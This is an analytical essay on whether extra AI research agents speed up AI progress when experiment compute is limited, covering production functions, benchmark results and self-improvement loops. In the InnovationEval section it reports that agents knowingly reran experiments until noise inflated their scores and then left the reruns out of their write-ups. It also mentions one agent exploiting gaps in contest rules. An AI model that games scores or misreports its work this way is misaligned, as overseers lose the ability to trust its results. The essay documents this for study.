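To isolate the effect of cost, a lab could improve its serving software while keeping the model and the number of chips fixed, then record how many of the extra tokens went to customers and how many to its researchers. It could also give similar research teams different token budgets for a few months and compare how many tokens each team used and what it achieved.

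## What extra AI researchers add when experiments are limited by compute

An AI research agent needs chips to run on and additional chips to train and test the models that its ideas call for. The testing often costs more than running the agent, as it did in most of METR's speedrun trials. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for 3,000 hours. A thousand agents with the same allowance would keep about 4,200 chips busy for a month. So if a lab adds agents without adding chips, it has more ideas to test but fewer chips left for testing, because the new agents need chips to run on.

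The value of extra AI researchers depends on how far research labor can substitute for experiments. A careful researcher can sometimes rule out an idea by analysis, or learn from a small experiment what someone else would learn from a large one. But many ideas look good until somebody trains a model with them, and more thinking can't always replace training the model.

### A production function for research

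Economists describe this kind of tradeoff with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

research effort = (½ × *E*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

*E* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labor by people and agents combined. Both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about *σ*% more labor per unit of compute. At *σ* = 0, the scarcer input alone determines the result. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *E* × *L*. Whitfill and Wu also allow for the parallelization penalty, which the examples here leave out.

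Suppose a lab gets ten times the labor and no extra compute for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times what it was. At an elasticity of 2, *ρ* is 0.5, and research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times. The gap widens as labor grows:

| Research labor | Effort at *σ* = 0.5 | Effort at *σ* = 1 | Effort at *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
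| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 times | 2.00 | 30 | 240 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many agents the lab runs. There is a ceiling at any elasticity below 1, but not at 1 or above.

### The best split after a serving gain

The lab can also move chips between agents and experiments. The following example is derived from the formula and is not a published estimate. Suppose agents do all the research labor, and the lab has a fixed number of research chips, initially split half to agents and half to experiments, which is the best split at that point. Serving efficiency then rises by a factor *g*, while experiments need as much compute as before. If agents get a share *a* of the chips, labor is proportional to *g* × *a* and experiment compute is proportional to 1 − *a*.

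The lab should move chips until the last one adds as much in either use. Setting the derivative of research effort to zero gives:

*g*^*ρ* × *a*^(*ρ*−1) = (1 − *a*)^(*ρ*−1)

which rearranges to:

*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) = *g*^(*σ*−1)

The ratio of agent compute to experiment compute therefore falls after a serving gain if the elasticity is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. For a tenfold gain, the results are:

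| Elasticity | Agents' share of the chips | Copies | Research effort | Effort if the split stays even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8 times as many | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 91% | 18 times as many | 5.5 times | 4.3 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab halves the number of chips it gives to agents but still runs nearly five times as many copies. A fall in the agents' share of compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a lab is running fewer of them.

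The starting split between agents and experiments also matters. Dean's forecast for late 2027 has agents using 6% of the company's chips and experiments using 35%. If that split were optimal, a tenfold gain in serving efficiency would cut the agents' share to about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, though the company could still run 3.5 times as many copies. At an elasticity of 2, the agents' share would rise to 26%, and the company could run 43 times as many copies.

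For small gains, the elasticity hardly matters. If serving efficiency doubles from an even split, research effort rises by 37% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 50% at an elasticity of 2. The agents' share of the budget matters more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the lab's spending on each. If agents account for 5% of research spending, doubling their output adds only about 3.5%.

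OpenAI's agents probably use less than a tenth of its research compute, based on the rough estimates in the previous section. But the weighting rule assumes that the lab has found the best split of compute, which is doubtful when its researchers' use of agents has been doubling every month. If OpenAI still runs too few agents, an extra agent is worth more than the agents' small share of compute implies.

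A serving gain can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to write out many attempts, and better serving software speeds up that step. If experiments gained as much as agents did, the best split of compute between them wouldn't change, and research effort would rise by the full factor *g*.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute can probably do some of the work of people. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about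 2.6% in research compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58.

They then accounted for the growth of frontier models. A lab with ten times as many chips and models ten times as large can run no more full-size experiments than before. So they replaced research compute with the number of frontier-size experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. The result reversed because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages.

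The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same every year, and the second estimate depends on an input that nobody measured. The exact fraction doesn't affect either estimate, but both could be wrong if the fraction changed over time. The staff counts also include people who don't do research.

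Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone knows the right form for the production function, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They would rather measure directly how much research effort rises when models improve. This would require labs to publish what they spend on experiments and on running models for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that second kind of spending.

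Other models use values based on estimates of how well capital replaces labor in the whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. These values describe substitution between tasks that people or AI could do, and the paper leaves out experiment compute, so they are weak evidence about whether a lab can make do with fewer experiments.

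Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each colleague and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labor. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

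Under the equal-weight formula, 900 times as much labor doubles research effort if the elasticity is about 0.5, and multiplies it by 20 if the elasticity is about 0.93. The interviews therefore fit an elasticity somewhat below 1. The true elasticity is higher if part of the shortfall comes from agents duplicating one another's work. The sample was also tiny and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before any of these people had worked with capable agents.

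### Whether a lab should run any copies at all

Some writers think that running AI researchers would waste scarce compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that labs use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. To run AI researchers, a lab would have to take chips from its experiments, but a shortage of compute for experiments already slows its progress. On this argument, a lab should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers.

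In support, Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that the program would move perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute. If that is right and the production function has constant returns, compute should have much more than half the weight. Ten times the labor would then only double the rate of progress if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, and raise it by about 11% if the elasticity is 0.5. But the remark was offhand and covered all of the program's compute, including its main training runs.

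Even with those weights, running no copies is rarely the best choice. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 500,000 chips for experiments, and one chip can run one agent as good as a researcher. If the lab moves 1% of the chips to agents, it loses 1% of its experiments but has six times as much research labor. Research effort rises by 70% with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, and by 9% with the weights that fit the Gemini remark. Effort falls only if extra labor adds almost nothing without more experiments.

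The case for zero copies is stronger if we think of agents purely as a source of ideas. If a lab has enough compute for ten large experiments a quarter and already has a hundred proposals, a new proposal helps only if it is good enough to displace one of the top ten. A thousand more proposals would probably include a few that good, but somebody would have to recognize them before the lab uses compute to test them.

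Agents also do more than propose ideas. The people Forethought interviewed described several ways abundant labor could get more out of the same chips, but they disagreed about how much each would help.

One way extra AI researchers could help is by choosing better experiments. An interviewee thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so a lab that picked more of the valuable ones would gain a lot. Agents could also read the entire research literature, which no person can. Another interviewee replied that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could become.

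Smaller experiments are another way to save compute. The programming time for a small run usually costs more than the chips, so agents that write code quickly could run many more of these experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicted the full-size result, a lab could test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size run. But some methods work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helps large language models but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

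Agents could also prevent wasted runs by watching experiments around the clock, stopping failing ones early, and catching subtle errors. This would save the most compute in areas such as reinforcement learning, where bugs are common. It would save less on the largest runs, because researchers usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first. One interviewee also counted experiments that answer the wrong question as bugs. By that definition, the gain from avoiding bugs could be large.

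All these improvements make each experiment more informative, which has the same effect in the formula as more compute for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, agents that only add labor can at most double research effort. If they also make each experiment twice as informative, they can at most quadruple it. The elasticity therefore matters less if agents have good judgment about what to test.

### Tests on real research problems

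Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The published method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score for each attempt at a problem. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

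Owen and Bye report that neither of the two agents that had never seen SDPO came close to matching it, though each had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by adapting earlier methods it had access to. By a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part that followed the task's rules achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

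Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A lab with a thousand such agents would have to spend people's time, and probably more experiment compute, checking for exaggerated results.

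Starting from a better idea didn't fully solve the problem, because the models also struggled to carry ideas out. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the published gain even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

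Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for chips. The people who wrote the original papers graded its work as conference reviewers would. The two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

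The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing servers and reviewed the literature. Most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The researchers who wrote the original papers thought the agents' initial ideas were similar to their own, and they found some minor results interesting.

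Both agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was weak. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

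Each Opus agent stopped before using half of its budget for running the model, so cheaper inference would have made these projects cost less but wouldn't have improved them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests other automated research systems, also finds that compute is not the bottleneck.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, their reviews were clearly negative, and many of their objections also appeared in the AI reviews. More copies might therefore be useful if many agents wrote papers and an AI reviewer picked the best. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether that would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about them.

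Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat expert humans at improving a fixed score, including an automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record with new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found only marginal improvements. Fable 5 also exploited gaps in the rules.

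Extra copies help most on problems like these, where the score can be used to check each attempt. Nobody has published how much of frontier AI development is made up of such problems. If most of it is, the failures on open-ended questions matter less for the speed of progress.

FrontierML, a newer test that the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, sets 25 open problems in machine learning without giving agents a ready-made score. Each agent gets 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and has to decide how to measure its own progress before a hidden evaluation. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that none of five recent models reached the high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So the newest models still have trouble with research that requires them to judge their own results.

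Some reports are more favorable. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, only one of the system's three papers passed.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, which saved its researchers weeks of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* also reports Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. Those few decisions may be the most important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Training a model by known methods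 is closer to the engineering that agents did well in Kirgis and colleagues' study than to the invention that InnovationEval tests.

### More copies or better ones

If a lab gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and one agent in a hundred found a method as good as SDPO, each success would take 300,000 GPU-hours on average. Halving the cost of running the agents wouldn't reduce that number, but doubling their success rate would cut it to 150,000. Running more copies of the same agent would use more of the lab's scarce compute without lowering the amount needed per success.

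The same problem arises even if compute for experiments is plentiful, because there are parts of research that current agents can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard growth model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe. The paper instead treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, and lets agents do only a share *α* of them. However many copies a lab runs, its research capacity can't exceed:

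human researchers × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

Here *σ* measures how well one task can replace another. The table applies the paper's model with its value of 0.61. It compares the lab's research capacity with what its human staff could do alone:

| Share of research tasks agents can do | Agents equal to 10 times the human staff | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
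| 90% | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

If agents can do half of the tasks, a lab with ten agents for every human staff member gains 27% more research capacity by running ten times as many agents. If better models instead raised the share of tasks to 90%, the lab would have about two and a half times as much research capacity without adding agents, and further copies would become far more valuable. These figures assume that the lab can run every experiment the agents need, so a lab short of chips would gain less.

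## Whether efficiency gains made by AI feed on themselves

Serving code is one of the areas where extra agents should help most, because a lab can measure how fast the code runs and check that its output is correct. This makes a feedback loop possible, in which agents make the serving software more efficient, the same chips then run more agents, and those agents look for further improvements. The loop keeps its pace only if each gain increases the lab's research labor by at least as large a percentage as it increases the work needed to find the next gain.

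### From a faster kernel to a faster system

Much of this work concerns kernels, small programs that each run one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel saves time only on the part of the work that uses it. If it takes up a share *f* of running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

A kernel that takes 40% of running time and becomes 1.3 times as fast therefore raises capacity by only about 10%. The table shows the gain in capacity for other cases:

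| Kernel's share of running time | 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 80% | 23% | 67% | 400% |

The first clear case of AI speeding up production code was AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which Gemini models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the models then build on the most promising ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

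These gains are small, but AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Engineers can then optimize kernels where the savings would be too small to justify weeks of work.

### AI-written serving code in 2026

The clearest evidence on serving is OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which reports that Codex made token generation more than 20% faster. The old software divided work within a chip by splitting requests into a fixed number of pieces. Codex studied several weeks of customer traffic and wrote rules that adapt the split to the requests.

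Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the production kernels and found calculations that the servers could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Together with its other kernel improvements, these changes cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model that guesses its tokens in speculative decoding. It started and monitored the training runs, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. If token generation takes 75% of the time, as in the earlier example of speculative decoding, total throughput would rise by about 11%.

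A 20% fall in cost lets the same budget serve 25% more tokens (1 ÷ 0.8). That is a substantial gain for a system that OpenAI's engineers had already worked on for years. But when OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year, new chips added that much capacity in about two months.

The OpenAI figures don't show how much AI added beyond what people would have achieved. The company's engineers might have found some of the same improvements later. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the 20% includes the gain from the draft model, so multiplying the two could count part of the improvement twice. It credits Sol with large savings from better load balancing but gives no number.

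Google has published less about serving. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Google also uses it regularly to help design new TPUs, but gives no figure for AlphaEvolve's effect on the total cost of serving Gemini.

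### One turn of the loop

Suppose a lab's agents take six months to cut serving costs by 20%, and the lab uses the savings to run 25% more agents on the same chips. If *λ*, the exponent in the parallelization penalty, is 0.75, the agents do about 18% more useful work. If another 20% cut takes the same amount of work as the first, they find it in 5.1 months. If it takes 50% more work, they need 7.6 months, and the loop has begun to slow down.

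The first turn of the loop can be much larger if the lab also gives its research agents the chips that customers no longer need. Suppose customers use half of the fleet, research agents use 2%, and an efficiency gain lets each chip do 25% more work. If customers buy the same number of tokens as before, they need only 40% of the fleet, which frees a tenth of it. Giving all of that to the agents raises their share to 12%. They then have six times as many chips, each doing 25% more, so they can do 7.5 times as much work.

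Most of that increase comes from moving chips, which the lab can't do indefinitely. A second gain of the same size would free only 8% of the fleet, and the total freed can't exceed the half of the fleet that served customers at the start.

### The ceiling for a fixed model

Better code can't make a chip exceed its rated speed. By Epoch AI's calibration, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, so perfect code for the same model would raise throughput by these factors at most:

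1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 where arithmetic is the limit

1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3 where memory bandwidth is the limit

Two gains as large as OpenAI's would reach the first ceiling, and between five and six would reach the second. The real limits are lower, because no code keeps a chip at its full rated speed and some of the traffic between chips, which the 30% figure includes, is unavoidable. A leading lab also has less left to gain if its private software already does better than the public systems Epoch AI studied.

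Some improvements fall outside these ceilings even though the main model stays the same. Better load balancing can reduce the time chips sit idle. If chips go from being busy 60% of the time to 90%, the fleet produces 1.5 times as much, and perfect code could raise that to about 2.3 times where arithmetic is the limit. Where memory is the limit, a better draft model can raise throughput further.

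A lab can also save computation without faster chips by reducing the tokens its agents need for each task. For example, OpenAI's agent software normally limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens and loads descriptions of some tools only when an agent needs them.

Larger gains generally require changing the model itself. The lab can store the weights at lower precision, compress the KV cache or use fewer weights for each token (sparsity). In the earlier example, Kimi K2.6 needed 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, of which about 0.8 was for the weights. Halving the number of weights it uses for each token would cut the total to 1.1 milliseconds and raise maximum throughput by about 36%. Throughput would not double because attention would take as long as before.

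Distillation can save much more. But all these changes can make answers worse, and testing a new design usually means training models. Experiments on these changes therefore take more compute than experiments on a new kernel.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI could do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers. But each improvement would probably be harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

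They measure the balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, including work from before the loop began. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1, meaning each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency.

At an *r* of 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore takes four times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. At an *r* of 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, so twice as many workers finish it in about 71% of the time.

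The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that agents divide the work without waste:

| *r* | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Efficiency keeps improving even in a fading loop. At an *r* of 0.5, the lab gets a 16-fold gain in 15 years. At an *r* of 2, the same gain takes about two and a half years. Under the formula, efficiency would then become infinite within another year, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the loop first.

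In the growth equation given earlier, *r* equals *λ* ÷ *β*, where *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder. If *λ* is 0.75, the loop speeds up only if *β* is below 0.75. Agents that duplicate one another's work can therefore make the loop fade even when good ideas remain.

Measuring *r* from past progress is hard. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient in a year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If cumulative research effort doubled over the same year, *r* is 1.6, but if it quadrupled, *r* is 0.8. Labs were also adding compute for experiments, which accounts for part of the progress. Attributing all of it to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high for a loop in which only the number of researchers grows.

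Eth and Davidson think the evidence makes an accelerating loop plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model how far such a loop might go. Their model assumes that AI labor grows with software efficiency while experiment compute stays constant. It also includes diminishing returns to parallel labor and a limit on how good software can become.

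Both papers use "software" broadly, to include better training methods and more capable models. A more capable model can raise the quality of research as well as the number of researchers, whereas a faster kernel only lets the lab run more copies of a model. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the returns from efficiency improvements separately. Evidence that *r* is above 1 for AI research as a whole doesn't show that it is above 1 for serving code.

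### What could slow the loop

Experiment compute may limit the loop whatever the value of *r*. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 0.5, extra agents can at most double research effort, as the previous section showed. The loop would then fade unless experiments also became cheaper.

This objection is weaker for kernels than for most AI research, because an agent can test a kernel without training a model. But these tests still use chips. If agents write new kernels faster than the lab can time them, extra agents will mostly wait for results.

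Efficiency gains can also make experiments cheaper. AlphaEvolve's kernel did this for training, and better serving software does it for reinforcement learning. But many improvements to decoding don't make ordinary training cheaper, so the cost of experiments would probably fall less than the cost of running agents.

Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, discusses whether agents can replace compilers, the programs that translate a model's code into instructions for a chip. He quotes the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, who think agents still need a compiler so that they don't have to rebuild the same tools for each kernel. Barber also notes that an agent's search for faster code uses tokens and tool calls, which take time and money. At a large lab, the savings can easily cover the cost of the search. If a lab spends $20 billion a year on serving, a gain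 of 0.5% saves $100 million a year.

Improvements also get harder to find. The large software gains in the AgentX tests came from fixing systems that were poorly adapted to agents, and a lab can make each fix only once. New models and chips partly offset this because they need new kernels and settings. More capable agents may also find improvements that earlier ones missed, but that gain comes from better models rather than cheaper serving.

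Improvements also take time to reach the fleet. A faulty kernel can cause wrong answers for millions of users, so OpenAI has invested in tools such as FpSan, which helps check that Sol's kernels calculate correctly. In *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了，新的左脚踩右脚已经出现*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) points out that people still set the goals, choose the measures of success and decide which code goes into production.

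Suppose agents search for four weeks and people then spend two weeks on testing and release. Doubling the speed of the search shortens the cycle from six weeks to four, and even an instant search would leave two weeks. Automated checks can shorten testing and release, and a lab can release new software much faster than it can install new chips. Changes that require training a new model take longer, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to TPU designs take longer still because Google has to manufacture the chips before it can use them.

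### Whether serving gains are enough

Serving gains could meet Eth and Davidson's condition for a while, but they can't sustain a loop on their own. Even with an *r* of 2, a loop that relied only on better code for a fixed model would end after about 0.6 of a doubling if the ceiling is 1.5, or about 1.7 doublings if it is 3.3. Better load balancing and draft models could extend the loop somewhat, but they have limits too.

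If a lab reached the ceiling of 1.5 and used the whole gain to run more agents, it would get about 38% more useful research labor at a *λ* of 0.75. To go much further, the agents would have to find better model designs and training methods. The agents did poorly on InnovationEval, which tests that kind of work.

The lab has to redo much of the serving work for each new model. Suppose it introduces one every six months, and the software at first reaches only 70% of its eventual throughput. If engineers close the gap steadily over three months, average throughput over the six months is 92.5% of the maximum. If agents close it in two weeks, the average is nearly 99%, so the fleet produces about 7% more. The lab gets this benefit with every new model, but it doesn't grow from one model to the next.
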